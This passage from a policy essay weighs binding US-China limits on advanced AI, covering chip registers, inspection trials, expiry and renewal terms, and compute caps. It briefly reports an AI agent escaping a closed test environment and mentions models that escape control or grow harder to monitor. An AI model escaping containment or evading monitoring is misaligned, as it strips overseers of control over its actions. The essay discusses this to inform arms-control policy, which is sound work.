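Supporters answer that some of the worst dangers threaten both countries and that neither can deal with them alone. An American lead, for example, gives little protection against a Chinese model that escapes control. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) compares the two countries' interests across Mitre and Predd's five security problems. It predicts both competition and cooperation over sudden new weapons, shifts in the balance of power and general instability, but finds only incentives to cooperate against amateurs who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction and against AI that acts on its own.

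Governments that wait for better verification before agreeing to limits on advanced AI may find those limits harder to verify. As long as American companies and their partners supply most of the world's best AI chips, sales records show roughly where those chips went. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. Chips that China makes for itself will not appear in foreign sales records, so export controls may be making a future register of chips harder to compile. OpenAI says models are also becoming harder to monitor as they improve.

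A state can also lose freedom of action by refusing limits. OpenAI says that its pause in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, came "at a real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. Countries in a race face the same difficulty. Each is legally free to slow down, but has no real choice if slowing down means defeat. A limit that both sides kept would make slowing down a real option again, just as a limit on missiles can give leaders more time in a crisis.

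These benefits depend on compliance and on how close the danger is. Christiano and others who want an immediate slowdown think a needless delay would do much less harm than waiting until stopping is no longer possible.

The case for refusing limits is convincing against a permanent cap based on today's measurements. It is much weaker as a reason not to build verification, because governments can work on improving poor verification. Supporters of limits, meanwhile, can justify urgent preparation more easily than they can specify a cap that would still make sense in five years.

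### Terms both sides could accept

Opponents of binding limits could accept a limit that took effect only after inspectors had shown they could enforce it. In a joint trial, each country could secretly install a few thousand chips at ten sites and let the other's inspectors search for them. The two governments would decide beforehand how many sites the inspectors had to find. If they needed a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, six of the ten would be a reasonable minimum, though so few sites would give only a rough estimate. The sites would have to be temporary so that the search did not reveal permanent targets.

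To deal with fast change, the limit could expire after two years unless both countries renewed it, and a joint technical group could revise the measurements every six months. To protect defensive uses, companies could give hospitals, power companies and maintainers of widely used software early access to the best permitted models. Either country could leave the agreement after giving notice, but inspectors would stay until the notice period ended.

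Supporters of limits would have good reason to fear that a trial could become an excuse for endless delay. They could accept a trial if both governments set a deadline, paid for the work and began registering new chips immediately. While the trial ran, each country could report its largest training runs and promise not to start one using more than twice the compute of any earlier run. Either country could break that promise, but keeping it would require little sacrifice and would slow the growth of the problem inspectors had to solve. If the trial failed, the promise would continue for a fixed period while the two leaders decided what to do, so neither country could end the promise simply by letting its inspectors fail.

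Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could begin by having their officials exchange lists of data centers above a certain size, which wouldn't require either country to accept a cap. If the first lists included only sites that satellites can already see, neither country would give the other a new target.
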